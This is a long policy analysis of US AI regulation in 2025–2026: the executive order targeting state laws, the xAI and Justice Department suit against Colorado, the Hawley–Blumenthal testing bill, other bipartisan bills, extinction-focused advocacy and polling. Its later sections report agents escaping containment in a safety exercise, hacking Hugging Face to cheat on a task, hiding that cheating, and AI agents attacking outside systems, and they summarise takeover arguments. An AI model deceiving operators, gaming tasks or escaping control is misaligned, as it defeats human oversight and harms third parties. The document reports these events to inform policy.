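These carve-outs limit only the recommendation to Congress. They do not stop the Justice Department from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one. The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). But a state could not enforce that promise, and under Section 9 the order gives nobody rights against the government.

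### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Lawsuits are the order's strongest tool because a judge can block a state law. But the department has to show that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law, and conflict with the president's policy is not enough. No federal statute sets safety rules for frontier models, so a state law regulating those models has little federal law to conflict with.

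The Justice Department's two best-known filings both support lawsuits brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In April, the department joined xAI's case against Colorado. In August, it backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). It did so through a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its views (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). Minnesota's ban protects people from sexual abuse of their images, so the filing suggests that the White House's promise about consumer protection does little to shield such laws.

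### The Colorado suit

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, required reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a home. It was the broadest AI law any state had enacted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. It was also the only state law Trump singled out in the order, writing that it "may even force AI models to produce false results".

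xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* summarizes the company's arguments:

- **Free speech:** the law compels speech and discriminates by content and viewpoint.
- **Interstate commerce:** it regulates companies outside Colorado and burdens trade between states.
- **Vagueness:** its key provisions are too unclear to follow.
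- **Equal protection:** it treats people differently by group.

The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. Its own complaint centered on equal protection. The department argued that the law required developers to "discriminate based on race, sex, religion, and other protected characteristics", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). This argument would be of little use against a frontier safety law, which does not address discrimination between groups.

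All three parties soon asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines because legislators might replace or amend the law before it took effect. On April 27 a magistrate judge granted the request and paused enforcement. The pause protected companies from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Colorado had repealed the law by mid-July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). No ruling on the constitutional claims appears to be public.

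The administration therefore got the result it wanted without testing its argument in court. How much the suit contributed is unclear, because Colorado legislators had voted in 2025 to delay the law, months before Trump signed the order, and xAI could have sued without federal help.

### The Utah bill

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, sponsored a bill that would have required AI developers to have safety plans. It passed a committee in the 2026 session but died after the White House opposed it. The White House did not need a lawsuit or a grant condition to stop it. At that point the Commerce Department had not listed any laws, and the task force could not challenge a bill that had not passed.

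Utah was part of a pattern. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the White House was intervening in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked, and called the method "ad-hoc, whack-a-mole". A Republican legislator who needs the party's support has more to lose from such intervention than a Democrat in Illinois. The Utah bill's failure is still imperfect evidence of White House influence, because most AI bills fail. The Future of Privacy Forum found that only 9.5 percent of the 2025 bills affecting private companies' AI had passed, according to Pluribus News' *State lawmakers gear up for AI regulation battles in ‘26*.

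Having a Republican sponsor did not protect Fiefia's bill, and the order's carve-outs cover safety plans only if they are mainly about children.

### The missing list and the broadband money

Much of the rest of the order depended on the Commerce Department's list of state laws, which would suggest targets for the task force, identify the states that would lose money and start the FCC's deadline. The list would have no legal force of its own, so a state could keep enforcing a law that appeared on it. Some House members supported the review in a letter to the department, posted by the office of Rep. Gabe Evans. The department missed the March 11 deadline, and no list appears to have come out since. An honest list might have had to include laws from Republican states, which would have been awkward in an election year.

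Trump's order would bar states with laws on this list from "non-deployment" broadband funds, which pay for things other than building networks, but only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which Cruz had also used as leverage for the moratorium. About $21 billion was left after the administration approved every state's plan. A state could argue that Congress gave this money for internet access and never made AI policy a condition.

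The administration has also kept postponing the decision:

1. On March 6 it delayed guidance on the money, which was due five days later.
2. In June Arielle Roth, who runs the program, promised Congress guidance that summer.
3. On September 3 she announced another round of network building instead and left other uses of the money for later.

The later guidance must still name the states that lose money over "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). The agency first wants to know what the new round will cost. Its steps could take up to 277 days, or until about June 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) cites one outside estimate of $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. That would leave at least $11.7 billion, so the threat of losing money is large despite the delay.

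Republican senators are one reason to doubt that the administration will carry out the order in full. Deb Fischer of Nebraska wants some of the broadband money for farm technology, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana joined four non-Republican senators in a September letter demanding the overdue guidance on the funds, Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*. California accepted its main broadband grant by early November despite having SB 53. It disputed terms on net neutrality and telephone service, according to Neenan (2026) in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*.

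### The FCC and the FTC

The FCC's task matters most to safety groups, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly disclosure laws and a federal disclosure standard could replace them. The order cites no statute that gives the FCC power over AI models. The agency normally regulates communications, so a court might well find that it lacks that power. The FCC's deadline has not started because the Commerce Department has not issued its list.

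The FTC has a clearer legal basis, since Congress long ago gave it authority over deceptive business practices. On July 1, almost four months late, it proposed a policy statement. Under the statement, companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states would risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The FTC reasons that developers sell their models as helpful, so customers expect the most accurate answer and are deceived if the company secretly shapes it.

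Keith Fentonmiller objected in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that the commission had not identified one deceived consumer. He also argued that it ignored Supreme Court rulings on the First Amendment, including one that gave video games full protection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation asked the commission to withdraw the proposal (Noble and Tsukayama, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, 2026). The commission does not appear to have issued a final statement since.

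Even a final statement would have little effect on the frontier laws, because they do not regulate what a model answers. It would be more likely to affect a state law that required a chatbot to refuse certain requests.

### Whether anyone has challenged the frontier laws

Neither the Justice Department nor xAI is known to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The order allows for such a suit, because the Commerce Department's list must include laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. But a suit usually requires a company willing to bring it. The largest developers were already doing much of what SB 53 requires, and the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect.

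The closest test is xAI's separate suit against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A district judge refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI had appealed by spring 2026. SB 53's defenders would learn far more from a ruling on what a state may force an AI company to disclose than they have from the Colorado case. A victory for California would help them, although facts about training data and judgments about catastrophic risk are different kinds of speech.

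### Whether the order deterred the states

State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans wrote some of them, ABC News reported. Nearly every state with a session that year considered at least one, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a release from a technology trade association that opposes many of the bills. States enacted new laws almost as fast as in 2025, and New York and Illinois both completed their frontier AI laws after the order. Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois bill's Senate sponsor, responded to Trump's threat by calling her state "pretty independent".

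The bills were often narrower than in earlier years, but this change began before the order. In November 2025 James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator who had twice failed to pass a broad AI bill, was already planning a smaller one on hiring. Governors' vetoes and industry opposition had given legislators enough reason to scale back their bills.

The order did not deter the states as a whole, and it clearly did not deter Democratic states from regulating frontier models. Its effect on Republican states is less certain. None has passed a frontier safety law, and Fiefia's bill met direct pressure. The order may also have discouraged legislators from introducing other bills, which would not appear in any count.

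### The choices for lawmakers and advocates

Carrying on with state AI laws despite the executive order has worked best so far. No federal agency is known to have punished Illinois for its audit requirement. This approach is easiest for a state that can afford to lose some broadband money and whose leaders gain from defying Trump.

**Narrowing a bill to fit the order's carve-outs** can win Republican votes, particularly if the bill protects children, but the task force can still sue. A bill confined to children or state purchasing would also leave out most of the catastrophic risks that safety groups want to reduce. A state could still require safety tests for the AI it buys, because the order leaves purchasing to the states.

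**Delaying the start date** gives companies time to comply and lets legislators see what courts and Congress do, but in Colorado it also gave opponents time to sue and legislators time to repeal the law. A delay is safer when the state needs the time for something specific, such as finding qualified auditors, and when some duties begin sooner.

Advocates can start preparing for court while legislators are still writing the bill. xAI's claims are a useful guide to what a challenger would argue. Drafters can define key terms precisely, limit the duties to companies doing business in the state, and ask for facts about a developer's own practices instead of opinions on disputed subjects. They can also write the bill so that the rest survives if a judge strikes down one part. The state's attorney general would have to defend the law, so advocates need that office's support before the bill passes.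 Within three weeks of being sued, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement.

States can also use laws that aren't specific to AI, as eight did when they sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, their attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. Trump's order targets "State AI laws", so ordinary consumer-protection law is harder for the task force to challenge. But such suits usually come after a product is on sale, and they cannot replace a duty to look for catastrophic risks beforehand.

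## Writing risk bills that both parties can sponsor

A federal law requiring developers to look for catastrophic risks before releasing a model would need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore support from both parties. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal made an early attempt to win that support on September 29, 2025, when they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). The bill would prohibit developers from releasing a frontier model unless they took part in a federal testing program. The two senators had already written a joint plan for AI rules in the previous Congress and a bill to protect creators from AI in July 2025, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*.

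Senators Hawley and Blumenthal gave each party reasons to support their AI evaluation bill. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley's office presented the program as a way to track threats to national security, civil liberties and labor protections. Republicans worried about China could support tests of whether an enemy might turn a model into a weapon, and Democrats could support a check on large companies. The senators also put off the most divisive decision, which was what permanent rules to write for AI. Their bill would have the Energy Department test models first and then recommend rules to Congress.

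### How the testing program would work

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in Biden's order and in the three state frontier laws. It counts as a developer anyone who owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use. A company that heavily reworked another firm's open model could therefore have the same duties as the firm that trained it. The program would run as follows:

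1. The Energy Department sets it up within 90 days of the bill becoming law.
2. Developers take part and hand over what the department requests for its tests, which can include a model's code, training data and weights.
3. The department offers standardized, classified tests, using attacks on a model's safeguards at least as strong as those it expects in the real world. Where feasible, it also arranges classified tests by outsiders.
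4. The developer receives a formal report on the risks the testers found.
5. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department sends Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. It updates the plan every year.
6. The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

If the department used all 90 days to set up the program, it would have 270 days to test models and write the plan. It would also have to prepare options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if that seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization", but it would gain no power to carry out a nationalization.

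A developer that refused to take part, or released a covered model without doing so, would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation. A company with $2 billion in annual revenue that released a covered model on June 1 and joined the program on July 1 would have broken the ban for 30 days and would owe at least $30 million, or 1.5 percent of its annual revenue. That is ten times the combined maximum it could owe for first violations under the three state laws. The senators set no maximum for the federal penalty. They also left open whether staying out of the program and releasing the model count as separate violations, which would double the penalty.

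The fine probably wouldn't hurt the largest AI companies, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged it high enough to do so. A full year of refusal would cost at least $365 million, which is less than 2 percent of a company's revenue if it takes in $20 billion a year. Such a company might rather pay than hand over its weights, although it would be openly breaking federal law.

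### What the text leaves out

S. 2938 requires testing but sets no pass mark, so in the example the daily fine stops on July 1 whatever the testers later find. The bill contains no "safety criteria", although Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a developer could not release a model until it met them. A company could learn from its report that its model deceives its operators and release the model anyway, much as it could have under Biden's order. The senators can fairly answer that nobody yet knows what a safe score would be, and that the program exists to find out.

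Some of the definitions are very broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. That would arguably cover both a chatbot that writes three paragraphs when its user asked for one and a model that disables its own off-switch. The definition of "scheming behavior" is more useful. It covers deceiving designers or operators, for instance by hiding abilities or trying to subvert oversight.

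The breadth of these definitions would do more harm to the program's data than to developers, who wouldn't owe a fine merely because a model fit one of them. The program's first task is to measure how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a term that includes every loss-of-control scenario. If trivial disobedience counts, almost every model would be nearly certain to cause an incident, and Congress would learn little from comparing them.

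The computing threshold will also become outdated. As developers find more efficient ways to train models, a dangerous one may need fewer than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. A July 2026 bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, instead defines frontier models by their performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health (Senator Warner's office, 2026). This definition would still cover dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. But a developer may not know whether a model is covered until someone has tested it, whereas a company can estimate computing power before training begins.

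Two other gaps concern timing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), objects that developers would not have to disclose anything before they trained a model or used it internally. The bill's text is less clear. A company becomes a developer when it takes steps to begin a training run, and the department could then request information. But the bill defines a covered system as one that a developer has already trained, and only release outside the company triggers the ban. A company could therefore argue that the department has no authority to request information about an unfinished model.

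Developers would also have no standing duty to report what goes wrong after release. Biometric Update quoted Daniel Ho of Stanford as saying that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough". Ho also wanted the government to collect reports of harmful events, to learn from failures that tests had missed.

### The choice of the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal do not appear to have explained publicly why they chose the Energy Department, but there is a good practical case for it. The department runs some of the world's most powerful computers and has long done national-security research, and its laboratories joined the government's taskforce on AI and weapons in 2024. Biometric Update predicted that civil-liberties advocates and industry would ask why an energy agency, instead of a new independent commission, should decide who may release a model.

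S. 2938 does not mention CAISI's voluntary tests or divide testing between CAISI and the Energy Department. A developer could end up with two federal testers using different methods, and with the NSA as a third since Trump's order of June 2026. Congress could sensibly give the Energy Department the compulsory classified tests and leave CAISI to develop public methods and publish what it safely can.

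The bill also provides no new money, so the Energy Department would have to pay for the program out of its existing budget. Leaving out the money may have made the bill easier for Republicans to support, but a program without staff could not test the models quickly or write a credible plan for Congress.

### Supporters, opponents and cosponsors

Safety groups welcomed the bill. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it "a welcome show of bipartisan support", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. A writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute liked that the bill set a precedent for compulsory evaluation and was willing to name superintelligence as a danger, but thought the plan for Congress should also address development in other countries.

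By the next autumn the groups were asking for more than S. 2938 offered. On September 16, 2026, a coalition that included Encode, the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, posted by ARI (2026), they asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government and for independent audits, and described these demands as a minimum. S. 2938 would not fully meet either demand, because it sets no standards and arranges outside tests only where feasible.

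Opposition is harder to document. *Review* (2025), a post on the security regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News, called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. The blog's *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) warned that AI industry opposition might stop the bill but named no company. The bill never came near a vote, so companies had little reason to campaign against it openly.

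Blumenthal was the bill's only cosponsor at first, and Marsha Blackburn became the second in March 2026. That June, Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed cosponsors from only Connecticut and Tennessee and showed no action since the Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Blackburn was the only one of the committee's 28 members to cosponsor it. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, could decline to schedule a vote.

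### The bill that Cruz blocked

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems, including government websites. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September that these attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger, and pressed for a vote on S. 2938, Solender reported. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before the election. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of their chamber's pending AI bills to move.

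On September 29, exactly a year after Hawley introduced S. 2938, Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Cruz objected. Warner's bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards for developers. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, adopt safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

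According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily while the country was racing China. He said he was working on his own bill on catastrophic risk with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

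Those talks had already stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that he and Klobuchar had not yet agreed on a text, so his committee could not take up a bill until after the election. This weakens his complaint about haste, since he had no agreed alternative to offer. His other objections were more substantial, and some would apply to S. 2938, which also gives an agency considerable power and does not address state laws.

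The objection is still poor evidence of how the Senate would have voted, because one Republican was enough to stop the request and no other Republican had to take a position. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who cosponsored Warner's bill, and Andy Kim of New Jersey, who spoke for it, are both Democrats.

At Hawley's hearing the next day, Blumenthal again urged support for S. 2938. The other Republicans on the subcommittee mostly sided with Trump. Roll Call reported that Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, while Ashley Moody asked witnesses about incident reporting and transparency. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use, the stage that S. 2938 covers least clearly.

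### Other risk bills with sponsors from both parties

Members from both parties sponsored several narrower bills on AI risk, apart from the chip bills and the GUARD Act on chatbots for minors.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Senators Chuck Grassley (R) and Chris Coons (D); Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Ted Lieu (D) | Ban retaliation against AI workers who report security flaws, violations or serious public dangers | Introduced May 2025 |
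| AI LEAD Act | Senators Dick Durbin (D) and Josh Hawley (R) | Treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective design or failure to warn | Introduced September 2025 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Senators Josh Hawley (R) and Mark Warner (D) | Require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs and other job changes caused by AI | Introduced November 2025 |
| Kill-switch bill | Representatives Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require a way for humans to shut an AI system down | Announced July 2026 |
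| AI-agent hacking bill | Senators Josh Hawley (R) and Chris Murphy (D) | Make developers and operators liable when AI agents hack | Introduced around October 1, 2026 |

None of the five bills appears to have passed either chamber. Hawley is a main sponsor of three and cosponsored the whistleblower bill, so bipartisan sponsorship in the Senate often meant Hawley and a Democrat, which is a weak basis for 60 votes. Grassley's sponsorship of the whistleblower bill is more encouraging, because he has defended whistleblowers in many industries and is not part of the populist right.

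The whistleblower bill would go further than California's SB 53 by protecting any employee or contractor, including one who reports a substantial danger to public safety when no law has been broken. It doesn't require a testing office or agreement on how dangerous AI is, but it depends on someone inside the company noticing a problem and being willing to report it.

Hawley and Murphy's bill would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call reported that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that state injury law could already cover many of these cases. He saw more difficulty with criminal law because some hacking offenses require proof of intent,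 a test that legislators wrote with human offenders in mind.

Ohm therefore encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful. This would be much easier for a victim to use than Hawley's recklessness standard, which requires showing that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Companies could object that strict liability would make them pay for attacks they had no reasonable way to prevent. Supporters would answer that developers know their models best and can insure against the cost.

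Under the kill-switch bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a separate bill based on the same idea. A switch would help most with a model that runs only on its developer's computers. It would do little about copies of an open-weight model that other people had already downloaded, or about a model that had escaped to another network.

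The job-reporting bill has little to do with catastrophe, but it gives safety groups something to offer Hawley and others who care most about workers. Legislators can support counting layoffs without taking a position on how to prevent them.

Other proposals addressed the reporting gap that Ho identified. In June 2026 a House Republican introduced a bill to make developers report serious safety failures and security breaches to the federal government, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Obernolte and Lori Trahan's much broader Frontier Act combined safety rules with a national standard.

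### What a bill can achieve without passing

Only a few percent of bills in a typical Congress become law, so judging S. 2938 solely by whether it passes would be unfair. Its supporters can hope for smaller effects that should each leave some evidence.

Some advocates hope to have a finished bill ready when a crisis creates demand for it. Solender pointed out that Congress passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. The agent attacks of 2026 were a fair test of this theory because S. 2938 had been available for almost a year. Congress left for the election without voting on it, and Warner and Kennedy wrote their own bills instead of cosponsoring S. 2938. The evidence so far is against the theory, though Congress had only months between the attacks and the election.

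Later bills can also borrow from earlier ones. This clearly happened in the states, where Wiener turned the vetoed SB 1047 into SB 53 and Illinois enacted the audits that California had dropped. In Congress, compulsory testing did gain support. One example is Warner's 45 days of access. Another is a power to block unsafe models, which Senate negotiators had drafted by September 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That power goes further than S. 2938.

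But the resemblance does not show that Hawley and Blumenthal influenced anyone. Safety groups had proposed compulsory testing years earlier, and the summer's attacks gave every senator a reason to consider it. Better evidence would be another bill that shared features peculiar to S. 2938, such as the Energy Department's role or the definition of scheming. Warner did not adopt the Energy Department's role. His July bill would give the NSA access to models 21 days before release and create a risk board at NIST, with fines starting at $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. Blackburn is more likely to have borrowed from S. 2938. Her wide-ranging TRUMP AMERICA AI Act has a safety section that begins with a duty of care for chatbot developers, MeriTalk reported. Comparing that section with S. 2938 line by line would show how much she took, and interviews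 with Senate staff could reveal ideas she borrowed without copying the wording.

A bill may also recruit legislators to the cause of AI safety. S. 2938 did little of this, adding one cosponsor in its first nine months. Hawley still wanted compulsory testing a year later, but that isn't evidence of recruitment because he had wanted it from the start. A better sign would be a Republican who had stayed out of AI policy, cosponsored a modest bill and later backed a stronger one.

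These possible gains come with drawbacks. A senator can introduce a bill and claim to have acted without trying to get it a vote. Advocates spend scarce time on drafting and endorsements, and having many competing proposals makes it harder for leaders to know which one has enough support. The list was still growing by October 2026. A House Democrat circulated a draft bill to help people harmed by AI sue developers on the same day that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, released a framework on catastrophic risk, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

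Sponsors of the unpassed bills will have to reintroduce them in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that they were already turning to AI risk. Cruz will lose his chairmanship, so a new version of S. 2938 could get the committee vote that the original never had. If few Republicans besides Hawley sign on to the new version, Cruz's control of the committee was not the main obstacle.

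## Speaking openly of extinction and asking for a ban

Under S. 2938, a developer could release a dangerous model as long as the government had tested it. Some safety groups thought asking for so little misled people about the danger. They said plainly that advanced AI might kill everyone and asked governments to ban superintelligence.

### The argument over plain speech

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and ControlAI are the groups most committed to this approach. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, defended it in *A Case for Courage, When Speaking of AI Danger* (2025), an essay partly for people who work on AI policy. He argued that listeners take a belief less seriously when the speaker seems ashamed of it.

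Another reason to speak openly is to keep people's trust. An advocate who fears extinction but talks to Republicans only about China may look dishonest when the fear comes out. Critics of Humans First made this kind of charge when they called its conservatism a "wrapper".

Speaking openly of extinction may also produce better laws, because a legislator who hears only about hacking will probably write a law only about hacking. The June 2026 order on testing is similarly narrow, covering only cyber abilities. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, a duty to publish safety plans would not prevent it, so a group that believes this and asks only for published plans could get what it asked for and still fail to prevent extinction.

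Other advocates fear that speaking openly of extinction will lose them access and invite ridicule. Vance and Sacks had already mocked the movement's concerns. The 2025 AI Action Plan gives this view some support, since it included Americans for Responsible Innovation's leading requests and none of ControlAI's main ones. But the administration opposed binding rules anyway, so ControlAI might have done no better if it had not mentioned extinction.

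### A book, a statement and briefings for lawmakers

In September 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so they do not choose exactly what goals a system ends up with.
2. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks will make it pursue goals persistently, and some of those goals will differ from what its developers wanted.
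3. A system far more capable than people could take the resources they need to live, and they could not stop it.
4. Developers could not learn from this failure, because nobody would survive it.

The main dispute is over the second and fourth steps. Many researchers expect weaker systems to fail first in similar ways, which would give developers a chance to correct their methods. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method that works on a system too weak to escape can still fail on one strong enough to do so.

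In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for an international treaty under which nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. Their campaign also asked people to pledge to march on Washington if 100,000 others made the same pledge. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI center, endorsed it even though he doubted that AI would cause extinction. His support suggests that blunt language does not repel everyone in national security, although endorsing the book did not commit him to supporting a treaty.

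MIRI researchers proposed terms for a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that would limit the scale of AI training and track chips to verify compliance.

The Future of Life Institute sought wider support with its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. They included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, as did Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end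 of the year.

The statement was milder than the book. It mentioned extinction only at the end of a list of concerns that also included lost jobs and freedoms, and the ban it called for could be lifted. It also left open what counts as superintelligence, which is acceptable in a petition, but a law would need a definition.

ControlAI took the extinction argument directly to legislators. Its best-documented results come from the UK, where it briefed more than 70 members of the country's parliaments and assemblies between late 2024 and May 2025. García Martínez, who led the work, wrote in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that very few of them were up to date on the subject. By December 2025, more than 100 lawmakers had publicly backed the group's campaign. This is good evidence that politicians will listen to talk of extinction, but weaker evidence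 that they would support a ban, because the statement they backed asked for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

### The incidents and resignations of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, advocates had to argue mostly from theory and laboratory tests. Then more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to a task. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Common Dreams reported that Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged that programs escaped their control.

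The attack showed that agents could deceive their operators and break into another company without any human wanting them to. The agents were trying to complete an assignment, and the attack did not show that they wanted to harm anyone. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only a capable system pursuing the wrong goal, not malice.

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81* (2026), described a surge of public attention. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also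 left.

These warnings were harder to dismiss as the opinions of outsiders. By then Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were themselves calling for more government oversight, which put them at odds with Trump (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

### What the public told pollsters

Several polls followed within weeks. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders, 2026) reported the results of a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked directly about human survival, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compared answers over three years.

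| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Speed of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% little or none |
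| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Greater concern: people using AI to harm humanity, or autonomous AI agents doing so | 52% people, 33% agents |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | What US AI companies should do (four options) | 30% stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", 47% slow down |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
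| YouGov, 2023 and 2026 | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | Liberals: 42%, then 61%; conservatives: 45%, then 44% |

Most Americans were therefore willing to tell a pollster that they worried about human survival, which weakens the claim that talk of extinction sounds absurd to the public. But only 30 percent wanted development to stop, even temporarily. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it.

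Support for a halt depends heavily on the choices a pollster offers. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent said that developers should not build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe, or should never build it. Quinnipiac found much lower support for a halt, 30 percent, partly because respondents could choose a slowdown instead, and partly because the question covered "powerful" AI, which may already exist.

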